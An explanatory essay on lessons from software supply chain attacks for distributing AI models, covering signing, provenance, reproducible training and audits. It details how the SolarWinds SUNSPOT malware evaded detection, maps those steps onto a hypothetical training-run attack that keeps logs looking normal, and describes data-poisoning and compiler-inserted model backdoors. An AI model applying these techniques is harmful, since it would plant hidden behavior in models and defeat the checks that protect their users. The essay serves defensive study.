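# Lessons from software supply chain attacks for AI model files

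## How software packages and model files reach their users

A software supply chain is the steps, people and machines that take code from the programmer who wrote it to the computer that runs it. Almost all programs build on packages that strangers wrote, and those packages build on others. A serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used Java package, was hard to fix partly because the package often sat deep inside other software, up to twelve layers down, according to *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (2024), a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues.

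Trained machine-learning models are now distributed in much the same way as software packages. Both are *artifacts*, which here means files that somebody shares for others to use. Training a large general-purpose model costs a great deal and adapting a finished one costs far less, so a few organizations train such models and many others download them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) put the number of models on Hugging Face, the best-known site for sharing them, at about 1.7 million. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue that sharing models carries the same risks as sharing software packages, and that users can verify very little of what publishers tell them. Whether the lessons of attacks on packages apply to models depends on how each reaches its users.

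### The path of a Python package

`packaging` is a small Python library for handling version numbers. Its source code is in a public repository on GitHub, and its *maintainers* are the people with the right to publish new versions. The Python Packaging User Guide's *The Packaging Flow* describes how a package gets from source code to users. A configuration file holds the package's name and version and specifies a build tool. The build tool turns the source into two files: a source distribution, which contains enough to install the package from source, and a "wheel", which the user's computer only has to unpack. The machines and scripts that do this work are the *build pipeline*. The maintainers then upload both files to PyPI, the Python Package Index, which is the main *registry* for Python (npm is the equivalent for JavaScript). When a user types a one-line command, a program called pip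 downloads the wheel and installs it. Pip also fetches `packaging` when another package needs it, so many people have it without having chosen it.

Nothing in that route ties the wheel to the public source on GitHub, so a user has no guarantee that the file on PyPI came from that code. Willison describes this as a key problem in *PyPI now supports digital attestations*. Anyone with the upload password could build a wheel from altered source, and people reading the GitHub repository would see nothing wrong.

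A *signature* closes part of the gap. The signing software computes a hash of the file, which is a short string that changes if even one bit of the file changes. It then signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key's holder approved this exact file. PyPI accepted PGP signatures, an older kind, for years. Few maintainers used them, users could not verify a significant share of those that existed, and PyPI dropped them in 2023.

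PyPI now relies on two newer mechanisms, trusted publishing and provenance attestations. With *trusted publishing*, the registry gives a short-lived credential to a build workflow that the maintainers have approved in advance, so there is no stored password to steal. A *provenance attestation* is a signed statement of where, how and from what source an artifact was built. PyPI (2024) announced support for attestations in November 2024, and they are included by default when a project uploads from GitHub through trusted publishing with the standard tool. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* shows that the attestation for the `packaging` 26.0 wheel identifies the repository (pypa/packaging) and the workflow (publish.yml).

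PyPI's *Attestation internals* warns that the workflow that publishes a file may not be the one that produced it, which limits what an attestation can prove. Attestations also help only if someone checks them. *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* recommends recording the expected publisher in a project's list of dependencies, so that a script can raise an alarm when a release has a different publisher or none.

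A *reproducible build* is a stronger check than either. If the same source, built in the same specified way, always produces a bit-for-bit identical file, anyone can rebuild the package and compare the two files without having to trust a statement about the build. Over 96% of the packages in Debian, a Linux distribution, now pass continuous tests of this kind, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026).

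### The path of an open-weight model

Llama 3.1 8B is a language model from Meta with about eight billion *weights*, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves. It is an *open-weight model*, meaning people can download the weights, but Meta has not released the training data.

To build a model like this, developers gather, clean, filter and often label data, then pick a software framework such as PyTorch. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model's output comes close to the examples. For language models, human raters also score answers during training to steer further adjustments. The data, code, machines and settings together make up the *training pipeline*, the counterpart of the build pipeline. It tends to be much messier than a build pipeline. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that developers often train in a series of improvised steps, spread over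 several systems, that no central file records. Because training is expensive, many libraries also let developers feed new data or code into a run that is already under way. Few outsiders could afford to retrain a large model just to check it, whereas a maintainer can rebuild a wheel for almost nothing.

Meta then saved the weights to files and uploaded them to Hugging Face, a *model hub*. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured the whole repository at about 30 gigabytes. A model can come with more than weights. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, say users also have to trust tokenizer files (which govern how the software cuts text into pieces), adapters (small add-on sets of weights) and the code that runs the model. The publisher usually adds a model card, a page describing what the model is for and how it was made,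 but nothing prevents the publisher from lying on it.

The format of a weight file also affects whether it is safe to open. *Pickle* is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and opening a pickle file can run any code its author put inside. A file presented as a model can therefore take over the machine before anyone runs the model. Chaudhuri and colleagues recommend replacing pickle with *safetensors*, a format that holds only numbers and a header listing their names, shapes and positions, with no code to execute. This addresses malicious code in the file but does not show whether the numbers themselves are any good.

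Quantization adds a step to model distribution that has no close equivalent for Python wheels. People who run models on their own computers typically download a *quantized* copy, in which the weights have been rounded to fewer bits to save memory. Someone other than the developer usually makes this copy, and the developer's signature does not cover it. The person who made the copy can sign it, but this only establishes who made it, since someone who tampered with a copy could also give it a valid signature.

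Liu and Tsai asked whether an outsider could repeat the rounding and get identical bytes. In August 2026 they examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of GGUF files, a common format for quantized models, and found files they could assess in 198. None of the 198 included enough information to repeat the rounding under their protocol. The omissions are understandable, because GGUF has no field for the build environment and publishers would have had to record it elsewhere. For four repositories of Qwen models, Liu and Tsai supplied two technical settings missing from the model cards and reproduced seven of eight quantized files exactly on standard x86 processors. The method failed for an older release of llama.cpp, the software that does the rounding. The problem at this last step is therefore mostly poor record-keeping, which publishers could fix, but the same should not be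 expected of the training run that came before it.

### Four things a user takes on trust

A *supply chain attack* reaches its victims through an artifact they already trust. It is deliberate, whereas an ordinary vulnerability is usually an honest mistake. Chaudhuri and colleagues take this distinction from the programmer Russ Cox. An attack is a malicious alteration of software before delivery, whereas the Log4j flaw came from features that its developers had added for innocent reasons. A supply chain attack also differs from a direct intrusion, in which the attacker breaks into the victim's own systems, for instance with a stolen password. It often begins with an intrusion at a supplier, but it reaches the supplier's customers through an update they install rather than a break-in.

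The *payload* is the part of the attack that does the harm after delivery. It may be a *backdoor*, hidden behavior that somebody planted on purpose and that serves the attacker when a *trigger*, some input or circumstance, activates it. *Dwell time* is how long a compromised artifact circulates before anyone discovers the compromise.

Whoever installs a package or loads a model relies on four separate beliefs, and attackers have broken each of them in software.

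1. The name is the one the user meant. In *typosquatting*, attackers publish malicious packages under names that a hurried user will mistake for popular ones.
2. The maintainer is honest. A contributor to xz utils, a compression tool found on most Linux systems, spent about two years earning the right to publish releases and in 2024 used it to ship a backdoor.
3. The process that made the file was sound. Intruders at the software company SolarWinds slipped their code into the build, and in 2020 customers were installing genuine, signed updates that contained it.
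4. The content is harmless. In 2018 the JavaScript package event-stream brought in a dependency with an encrypted payload aimed at the users of a single bitcoin wallet.

Real attacks usually break more than one of these, but it is useful to distinguish them because a defense for one can be worthless for another. A signature will expose a thief who has stolen only a maintainer's upload token, provided that users check for the signature. It doesn't help against the xz contributor, who had every right to publish, or against the SolarWinds attack, in which the company itself signed the bad updates. Checking the content requires looking at what is in the file. A programmer can do this with a package, but nobody can yet do it comparably with a model file containing eight billion numbers.

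### The proposal to sign models

Meiklejohn and colleagues compare the two paths. Training code corresponds to source code, training data to some of the dependencies, the training run to the build, and the finished model to the package. An attack on any stage of the software path therefore has a counterpart for models. The paper lists cases for several stages: over a hundred instances of malware on Hugging Face, accounts posing as reputable organizations, and 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, which could have let strangers upload models under other people's names. Researchers found the leaked tokens, which were an opportunity for attack, and some of the other examples are researchers' own demonstrations.

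That is the first half of the claim that the following sections test, which is that models inherit the software problem and add opacity. Meiklejohn and colleagues mostly mean by opacity that users cannot verify what a publisher states about a model's origin. The Google white paper, which Meiklejohn co-wrote, makes the stronger claim that an expert can take apart an ordinary compiled program and work out what it does, but people can only observe a model's behavior on a small fraction of possible inputs.

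The 2025 paper more modestly proposes that publishers sign their models with Sigstore, an open-source signing project that grew out of the response to SolarWinds. Hugging Face already lets publishers sign uploads with keys they manage themselves, but fewer than 2% of models on the hub use the feature. Sigstore removes the need for a long-lived key. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one at Google or Microsoft, and receives a certificate that ties a new key to that identity for about ten minutes. The publisher signs the model's hash with this key, and the signature and certificate go into a public log that anyone can add to but nobody can delete from.

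The log is the most important part because it lets users check that they are being offered the same version as everyone else, and lets publishers who monitor it spot releases that somebody else signed in their name. The idea comes from Certificate Transparency, a similar log for website certificates that followed the 2011 hack of the Dutch certificate issuer DigiNotar. The log can detect abuse but not prevent it, and it depends on publishers monitoring it.

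The paper anticipates the reply that all this is premature, or too expensive, or not the most urgent problem. On expense it has a good answer. Hashing takes up most of the time for large models, and the library speeds it up by splitting a big file into chunks $C_1, \dots, C_n$, hashing each one, and hashing the resulting list:

$$H(H(C_1)\,\|\,\dots\,\|\,H(C_n))$$

where $\|$ means joining strings end to end. Llama 3.1 8B took about a second and a half to hash and sign. The largest model in the test, Llama 3.1 405B, took 32 minutes for 2.3 terabytes. That was on a server with 128 virtual processors, which most people who download models do not own, and they have to compute the hash again to verify it. On urgency the paper has its list of incidents and not much more.

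Publishers have begun to sign their models. In April 2025 Google (2025) announced the first stable version of the signing library, made with the chip company NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the signature format as a standard. An OMS signature is a separate file that lists every file in the model's bundle with its hash. The signature covers the whole list, so verification fails if anyone swaps the tokenizer or the weights. Publishers can sign with Sigstore or their own keys. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalog since March 2025. Checking has not kept pace with signing, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in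 Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes enforcement at the point of download as still manual, so a tampered model will load unless somebody has set up the check.

Even if every model were signed, most of the opacity would remain. As Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge, a signature alone gives users no information about what a model does or how its developers made it. Their second proposal partly addresses how a model was made. A developer would publish a short cryptographic fingerprint of the training data, and could later prove that a particular item was or was not in the set without revealing the rest. Computing the fingerprint for 100 million items took 96 seconds. However, a dishonest developer could fingerprint a clean dataset and train on a different one. To rule that out, the developer would have to prove that the training run used the fingerprinted data. When the paper appeared,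 no method of proving this while keeping the data secret had worked for large models with a reasonable amount of computation.

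## The SolarWinds build compromise and attacks on training pipelines

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their computer networks. The intruders who backdoored its 2020 updates added their code while SolarWinds' servers were compiling the program. A training run is also a long automated process that turns inputs people can inspect into a file they mostly can't, so the same attack might work there.

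*Build integrity* means that an artifact is exactly what the reviewed source should produce. SLSA, an industry framework for supply chain security, treats it separately from source integrity. According to SLSA's *Supply chain threats*, build integrity requires building from the correct, unmodified source by the producer's own recipe, with no tampering between stages. Source integrity requires that every change to the source reflects what the producer intended. Because intent is hard to check, SLSA uses approval by two authorized people as a proxy.

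SolarWinds reports in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* that the intruders did not modify its source code repository, so reviewing every line of Orion's source code there would not have revealed the backdoor. The backdoored component also had a valid signature, because SolarWinds had signed the altered file itself. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), the report that made the attack public, dates that signature to March 24, 2020.

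### How SUNSPOT altered the build

A program known as SUNSPOT altered the build to insert a backdoor known as SUNBURST. SUNSPOT stayed on SolarWinds' build server, and customers received only SUNBURST. The security firm CrowdStrike, which helped SolarWinds investigate, published an analysis of how the program worked, titled *SUNSPOT*.

SUNSPOT started whenever the server booted, under a name that made it look like part of Windows. Every second, it checked the running programs for MsBuild, the Microsoft tool that directs compilation. Checking that often gave it time to change a file before the compiler read it.

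SolarWinds had more than 70 other products, so SUNSPOT also had to identify Orion builds. It read MsBuild's command line from memory and checked whether the command pointed to the Orion project. If so, SUNSPOT computed the hash of one source file and compared it with the hash of the version that the attackers had prepared for. It also checked the hash of its own replacement file, and went ahead only if both were correct. If SolarWinds' programmers had since edited the original, a swap might have broken the build, and somebody would have investigated.

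SUNSPOT then saved a copy of the original and put the altered version in its place, and the compiler processed it like any other file. The attackers had wrapped their code in instructions that turn off compiler warnings, which kept any warnings it might trigger out of the build log. When MsBuild finished, SUNSPOT restored the original, so anyone who opened the source folder afterwards would have found the correct file.

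The attackers also designed SUNSPOT to finish any swap in progress before exiting when signaled to stop, because killing it halfway could have left altered source code behind.

SUNBURST did nothing for up to two weeks after a customer installed the update, then contacted the attackers' server for instructions. FireEye found that it could run programs, transfer files and disable system services, and that it disguised its traffic as Orion's.

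### Dates and scale

SolarWinds has revised its date for the break-in. In January 2021, its *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* put the earliest suspicious activity in September 2019, and Krebs on Security (2021), a security news site, gave the day as September 4. Many accounts still use that date. In an update that TechTarget dates to May 7, 2021, the company said the intruders had been in its systems for at least nine months before a test run in October 2019, which puts the first access in January 2019 or earlier. SolarWinds still did not know precisely when or how the intruders had got in.

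| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2019 or earlier | Intruders gain access to SolarWinds' systems |
| October 2019 | They test whether they can insert code into an Orion release |
| February 20, 2020 | They compile SUNSPOT, going by the timestamp in the file |
| March to June 2020 | SolarWinds releases Orion versions containing SUNBURST |
| June 2020 | The attackers remove SUNBURST from the build environment |
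| December 12, 2020 | SolarWinds learns of the attack from outside |
| December 13, 2020 | FireEye publishes its findings |

SolarWinds learned of the attack at least about 23 months after the intruders first got in, and about eight and a half months after it signed the backdoored component. MITRE ATT&CK's *SolarWinds Compromise* records that in April 2021 the US and UK governments attributed the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR.

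The figure of 18,000 often given for the attack's victims is the number of customers who may have downloaded an affected version. SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 of them through SUNBURST. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers with no internet connection, where SUNBURST could not receive instructions. The estimate comes from a sample of internet address lookups, and SolarWinds had an interest in a low number, but US agencies gave a similar picture. FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA's *Joint Statement* (2021) said that a "much smaller number" than 18,000 had been hacked, and that fewer than ten federal agencies had been identified among them at that point.

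A provenance attestation probably would not have exposed the altered SolarWinds build. The build platform produces the attestation, and SUNSPOT swapped the file after the build had started. An attestation could therefore have named the right repository and source version and still have accompanied a backdoored file. For SolarWinds, SLSA recommends stronger security on the build platform. It recommends provenance against a related attack on Webmin, a server administration tool, in which the attacker had the build system use source files that did not match the repository.

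### The same steps in a training run

In this analogy, the training job is the compiler, and the data and training code are its source code. The training log corresponds to the build log and records measurements such as the *loss*, which is how far the model's output is from the training examples. The final check is the evaluation that developers run on the finished model before release. The table compares SUNSPOT's steps with those of a hypothetical attack on a training job.

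| SUNSPOT's step | Counterpart in a training run | Safeguard the step would defeat |
|---|---|---|
| Checked every second for the compiler | Malware on the training machines waits for a job to start | Scans of the data and code between jobs |
| Recognized the Orion project | It recognizes one important run by its settings | Small trial runs, which would stay clean |
| Checked hashes so that the build would not break | It acts only on the file versions its authors prepared for | Crashes and error alerts |
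| Swapped one source file | It changes some of the data or code that the job reads | Review of the stored dataset and code |
| Suppressed compiler warnings | It keeps the loss and other logged measurements looking normal | Monitoring of the training log |
| Restored the original file | It puts the original data or code back | Inspection of the inputs after the run |
| Left SolarWinds to sign the result | The developer evaluates and signs the altered weights | Standard evaluations and the signature |

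Parts of an attack on a training pipeline would be easier than the attack on Orion. A compiler rejects code with a single misplaced bracket, whereas a training job will usually keep running if its data includes a strange document. The elaborate precautions that the Orion attackers took against a failed build would therefore matter less.

An intruder could also tamper with only a few training steps. Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a change made early in the run can persist to the end. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) points out that every later step may be computed correctly from a corrupted starting point. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) notes that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor.

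An attacker who altered training data would have less control over the result than the SolarWinds attackers had. They wrote SUNBURST's behavior in code, and the compiler translated it exactly. Altered training data can only influence what the model learns, and later training may weaken the effect.

Attackers might not need access to the training machines, because a training job, like any other program, depends on packages. In *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2025) devised attacks in which innocuous-looking code enters through a dependency and makes the model less robust. They also analyzed discussions in the 50 leading machine-learning projects on GitHub and found about the same awareness of supply chain security as in other open-source projects. Machine-learning developers, however, have this additional kind of attack to guard against.

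### Why a training run is hard to reproduce

The standard remedy for an attack like SUNSPOT is a reproducible build. The usual definition, from Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, requires only that an identical rebuild be possible. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* uses the term "verified reproducible build" only for a result that someone has independently rebuilt and compared.

If SolarWinds had been able to rebuild Orion reproducibly on a clean machine, the result would have differed from the compromised build and exposed the attack. Its customers could not have done this, because Orion's source is not public. After the attack, SolarWinds began building its software in three separate environments with separate credentials and comparing the results, so that an intruder would have to compromise all three. The comparison would still miss the tampering if every environment used the same backdoored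 compiler, a possibility Ken Thompson made famous.

The most obvious obstacle to checking a model by rebuilding it is the amount of computation required. Open-1B, from the company Gensyn, is a small language model with 1.6 billion weights. Training it took 48 NVIDIA H100 processors 29.5 days, or roughly 34,000 processor-hours. Rebuilding it would take about as much computation again, and the largest models need far more.

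Even someone who could pay to repeat a training run would probably get different weights. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision and round after nearly every operation, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ in their last digits. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into many parts and adds them in parallel, and different GPUs split it differently. Training involves a vast number of these sums, and each step builds on the one before, so tiny differences grow.

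Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, using the same software version and random seed and turning on the available settings for deterministic operation. Runs on the same type of GPU matched, but runs on different types produced different weights. Donaghy and colleagues list further causes of such differences: some chips round once where others round twice, some treat numbers very close to zero as zero, and random number generators on different platforms give different sequences from the same seed.

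Many training runs would not repeat exactly even on identical hardware, because the developers never turned on the deterministic settings. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an attempt to repeat one of the more open training runs available, which produced a model with 150 million weights at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The released files did not include the training settings, so the researchers recovered them from Ai2's scripts. Two reruns with the same seed ended up 1.12 apart on the study's measure, and one of them was 1.15 from the released model, so it differed from the original about as much as the reruns differed from each other. That is reassuring about Ai2's recipe, but an auditor who accepts differences this large would also miss tampering with a smaller effect.

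Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, cites a more optimistic view from the US Software Engineering Institute, which has argued that people overstate the problem and that careful control of seeds and parallel operations solves much of it. This view is partly right. PyTorch's own guidance allows for repeatable training on one platform and software release, but generally does not guarantee identical results between CPUs and GPUs. A developer with its own cluster can work within that limit more easily than an outside auditor.

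Outsiders also lack the training data, which even an open-source model need not include. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, published in October 2024, requires the code, the weights and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. Hatta explains that it does not require the data itself because many datasets contain personal information or copyrighted text that developers cannot legally redistribute. But a substantially equivalent model is useless for a bit-by-bit comparison. Publishing the data would not be enough either, as Hatta notes that the weights also depend on compiler versions, GPU drivers, the connections between machines and the random numbers drawn during the run. Even releasing all 17 components in the most demanding tier of the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework does not guarantee identical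 weights.

### Replaying and checking parts of a run

Several groups have found ways to check a training run, mostly to catch dishonest contractors. Srivastava and colleagues imagine a small company that pays a service to train its model and later suspects that the service added a backdoor. An auditor repeats the training on its own GPUs. The service and the auditor each save hashes of the weights at regular intervals and combine them into a single hash. If the combined hashes differ, a binary search through the saved hashes finds the first interval where the runs diverged, which a judge can recheck with little computation.

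For this to work, honest runs on different GPUs have to match exactly. The trainer calculates at 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each intermediate computation, which removes most hardware differences. Occasionally a value is so close to a rounding boundary that one GPU rounds up and another rounds down. In those cases, the trainer records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. About 20 to 25 corrections per training step were enough to keep the runs identical.

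The scheme increased training time by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 for the trainer and 1.3 to 1.7 for the auditor. These increases are modest, but the largest model tested had only 117 million weights, and the method does not yet cover training spread across many machines, which is how developers train large models. The auditor also has to repeat the entire run.

A cryptographic proof would remove the need for a trusted auditor, but it would be far slower. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images for a network of about 10 million weights, whereas their own method took six seconds. Another option is to train inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of the hardware that signs a statement about what it ran. This also slows training, and clients lose the guarantee if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU.

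Open-1B divides the audit among many people. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every addition and of the training data, so that a single ordinary computer can repeat any step of the cluster's work and get a bit-for-bit identical result. Gensyn published the pretraining data, the code, a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model partway through training) for every 100 steps, and a hash for each step. Volunteers can each verify a few of the roughly 85,000 steps, a number estimated from the amount of data and the batch size. Repeating one step would take a single H100 about 15 minutes.

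Reproducibility made the training about five times as expensive as an optimized PyTorch run, even after the developers switched to lower-precision numbers to limit the cost. They also trained on about a tenth as much data as a comparable model, OLMo 2 1B, and Open-1B scores lower on benchmarks as a result. These figures are the company's own. Auditors also depend on RepOps, Gensyn's proprietary library for the arithmetic, so they have one more piece of software to trust. Still, Open-1B is good evidence that nondeterminism is an engineering problem that can be solved at extra expense, at least at this scale.

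Xia and colleagues reduce the cost by checking only a sample. Their system, ReplayAudit, is for *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The provider records every step, saves periodic checkpoints and commits to all of it with a hash. Only then does the auditor choose which steps to replay, so the provider cannot tidy up the ones that matter. If $k$ of $N$ steps would fail the check and the auditor picks $s$ at random, the chance of catching at least one is

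$$P = 1 - \binom{N-k}{s}\Big/\binom{N}{s}$$

An auditor who randomly samples ten of 200 steps has a 5% chance of catching a single bad step, and a 41% chance of catching at least one if ten are bad. Random sampling is therefore weak against an attacker who needs only a few steps. Replay has to start from an earlier checkpoint, so it may also cover bad steps that the auditor did not select.

To improve the odds of catching tampering, ReplayAudit focuses on steps where the loss or the size of the weight update looks unusual. This worked for some kinds of tampering. In tests on a model with seven billion weights, it flagged 9 of 15 steps with an altered learning rate (the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights), but only 1 of 15 steps where the provider had skipped the update. On a smaller model, targeted audits took 49% and 67% less time than random ones in two learning-rate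 tests, but 38% more time in a test for skipped updates. Xia and colleagues set the sample sizes using their knowledge of where the tampering was, which a real auditor would not have. The results suggest that watching the training log is a poor defense by itself, since most of the skipped updates did not stand out even though nobody had disguised them.

A model developer in SolarWinds' position, honest but with an intruder in its systems, has some advantages over an outside auditor because it has the data and can use the same type of hardware for the replay. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. A developer could replay randomly chosen steps on separate machines with separate credentials, which would be the closest equivalent of SolarWinds' three build environments. The replay would have to read a protected copy of the data and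 code, since an intruder who controlled the inputs to both runs could make them match.

No form of replay helps if the agreed dataset was already poisoned, because the audit would reproduce the backdoor and report a match. Xia and colleagues explicitly exclude this case, which is a failure of source integrity. Reproducible builds have the same limitation when the source code is malicious.

### The closest real cases

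In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. It said that its commercial models and online services were unaffected, and that rumors of damage involving 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars were greatly exaggerated. The company later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. This was a case of tampering with training, but its resemblance to SolarWinds is limited because the intern was an insider who disrupted research and, by ByteDance's account, no altered model reached users.

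The attack on Ultralytics in December 2024 was much closer in method to the SolarWinds compromise. Ultralytics develops YOLO, a popular family of image-recognition models, and publishes a Python package for training and running them. An attacker exploited a weakness in the project's automated GitHub workflow to insert code while the package was building. Two releases, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, installed a cryptocurrency miner on users' computers. The malicious code was not in the source repository, and the releases came through the project's approved publishing workflow, so their provenance looked valid. Within days, two more malicious releases followed, uploaded with a stolen token.

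This was a build compromise like the one at SolarWinds, and its victims were people who work with models. The attacker changed the package but not the YOLO weights. Anyone who trained a model with an affected version ran the attacker's code in their training pipeline, where a different payload could have tampered with the model.

As of October 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of an intruder altering a released model's weights through its training pipeline. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened. SolarWinds shipped SUNBURST for months without noticing, even though SUNBURST was ordinary code that had to contact a server, which a backdoor in a model's weights would not need to do.

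## Thompson's compiler backdoor and its counterpart in neural networks

A backdoored compiler could defeat even the comparison of separate builds that SolarWinds adopted. A compiler translates source code, which people can read, into the machine code that a computer runs. Programmers rarely read this output, so they have to trust the compiler. In his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described a compiler that adds a backdoor to other programs even though nobody can find anything wrong in their source code or in the compiler's own.

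If neural networks could carry a backdoor like Thompson's, inspecting the training data and code would not be enough to find it, and training a new model from the same data and code might not remove it.

### Thompson's argument in three stages

Thompson begins with an old programming puzzle, which is to write a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. He points out that another program can easily write this kind of program, which can also carry any amount of extra text and reproduce it along with the rest.

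Thompson then shows how a compiler can contain information that its source code does not. The C compiler is itself written in C. C programmers type `\n` to mean the start of a new line, and the part of the compiler that handles `\n` can use `\n` too, because the existing compiler already translates it. Suppose a programmer wants to add `\v`, for a character called the vertical tab. The existing compiler would reject `\v` in the new compiler's source, so the programmer writes the character's numeric code, 11, instead. After compiling and installing the new version, the programmer replaces 11 with `\v` in the source. The number no longer appears there, but every later compiler will still contain it, because each gets it from the compiler used to build it.

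In the last stage, Thompson adds two tricks to the compiler. The first recognizes the source code of login, the Unix program that checks passwords, and compiles it to accept either the user's real password or one that Thompson has chosen. Anybody reading the compiler's source would notice this, so the second trick lets him remove the evidence. It recognizes the source code of the compiler itself and inserts both tricks, using the self-copying method from the first stage. Thompson compiles this version once, installs it and deletes both tricks from the source. The installed compiler still inserts both tricks whenever it compiles the clean compiler source, and it still adds the backdoor whenever it compiles login.

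Thompson credited the idea to an Air Force study he had read on the security of Multics, an earlier operating system, but he could not remember the details. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, attributes the study to Karger and Schell. He also reports that Thompson successfully tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs and altered the tool for viewing machine code to hide the backdoor.

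Accounts differ on how the experiment ended. Wheeler says that nobody detected the attack. According to the online notes *Trusting Trust*, somebody noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. The notes attribute this growth to a bug in how the backdoor copied its own text, and say that rebuilding the compiler from assembly code happened to remove the backdoor.

### What the attack needs

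Thompson's attack depends on a compiler that recognizes its target and reproduces the backdoor in later compilers, with no trace of either behavior in the source code.

Like Thompson's compiler, SUNSPOT, which altered the Orion builds, recognized its target and left no trace in the source repository. But SUNSPOT did not reproduce itself, so deleting it from the build server would have ended the attack. A new compiler built with Thompson's compiler would still contain the backdoor, even if its source code were clean.

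The backdoor's weak point is that it must recognize the programs it modifies. If programmers rewrite the login program, the compiler may no longer recognize it, and if they rewrite enough of the compiler, the backdoor may fail to copy itself and disappear at the next rebuild. The backdoor could also trigger at the wrong moment and break something. Wheeler calls this *fragility* but warns defenders not to rely on it. An attacker can include many narrow patterns so that some still match after a change, and programmers who run into a malfunctioning backdoor may mistake it for an ordinary compiler bug and work around it.

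### Checking a compiler with a second compiler

Wheeler's remedy is *diverse double-compiling*. Henry Spencer suggested it in a short online posting in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out in detail in his paper, first published in 2005.

Suppose a company uses a C compiler, A, whose developers publish $s_A$, the source code they say A was compiled from. The company also has T, a C compiler written by different people. It wants to know whether A contains anything missing from $s_A$.

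The method relies on a difference between what a program does and the exact bytes in its file. The source code determines what the program does. The bytes also depend on the compiler, since two compilers will choose different machine instructions for the same job. The company runs three compilations, always of $s_A$:

| Compiler used on $s_A$ | Result if A is honest | Result if A has Thompson's backdoor |
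|---|---|---|
| A (preliminary check) | Identical to A | Identical to A |
| T | Clean compiler, in T's choice of instructions | Clean compiler, in T's choice of instructions |
| The compiler that T just produced | Identical to A | Clean compiler, different from A |

The preliminary check shows that compilation is repeatable, but a backdoored A passes it because it puts the backdoor straight back. Comparing T's output with A would not help either, since the two files would differ even if A were honest. However, T's output behaves as $s_A$ says an honest A should, so it chooses the same instructions as an honest A would. When the company uses it to compile $s_A$ again, the result should match an honest A bit for bit. Writing $c(s, X)$ for the file that compiler X makes from source $s$, the test is whether

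$$c(s_A,\ c(s_A, T)) = A$$

A takes no part in either of these two compilations, so it has no opportunity to insert its backdoor.

The test has several conditions:

1. The tester has A's source code. If a different compiler originally built A, the tester needs the source of that one too.
2. Compilation is deterministic, so the same source and settings always give the same bytes.
3. T understands the programming language in the way that $s_A$ requires, including any nonstandard features.
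4. Neither T nor the machine running the test contains a backdoor that would affect the result in the same way as A's.

T can be a poor compiler and extremely slow. It can even be malicious, as long as its backdoor does not affect this test. Wheeler suggests choosing a T that is older than A and shares no history with it, and running the test on a different kind of computer. An attacker would then need to have corrupted two unrelated compilers in matching ways, perhaps corrupting T before A existed.

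Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), gives a formal proof of the method and demonstrates it on four compilers. These include GCC, a large compiler used in industry, and a small Lisp compiler deliberately corrupted from the start for the test. Thompson's conclusion that people cannot trust code they did not totally create themselves now looks too strong for compilers, because a second compiler with different flaws is enough to expose the attack.

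As with a reproducible build, a match only proves that the file corresponds to its source code, which may itself be malicious. Wheeler also describes a "pop-up" attack, in which an attacker adds a self-reproducing backdoor to the source of one version of the compiler and removes it from the next. A reviewer who reads only the latest source won't find the backdoor, but the compiled file will still contain it if the bad version was used to compile that source.

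### A compiler that adds a backdoor to a model

Trained models also pass through compilers. A deep-learning compiler such as Apache TVM or Google's XLA turns a model into machine code for a particular phone, processor or graphics card, and merges or reorders its calculations to make it run faster. The trained model is analogous to source code, which raises the question of whether the compiled copy can have a backdoor that the original model did not.

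Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *ImpNet* that a compiler can insert a backdoor into a neural network. They modified the compiler TVM to add a small detector to a model during compilation. When the detector finds a trigger in the input, the compiled model returns an output chosen by the attacker. The training data, the weights and the original architecture (the layout of the network's calculations) remain clean.

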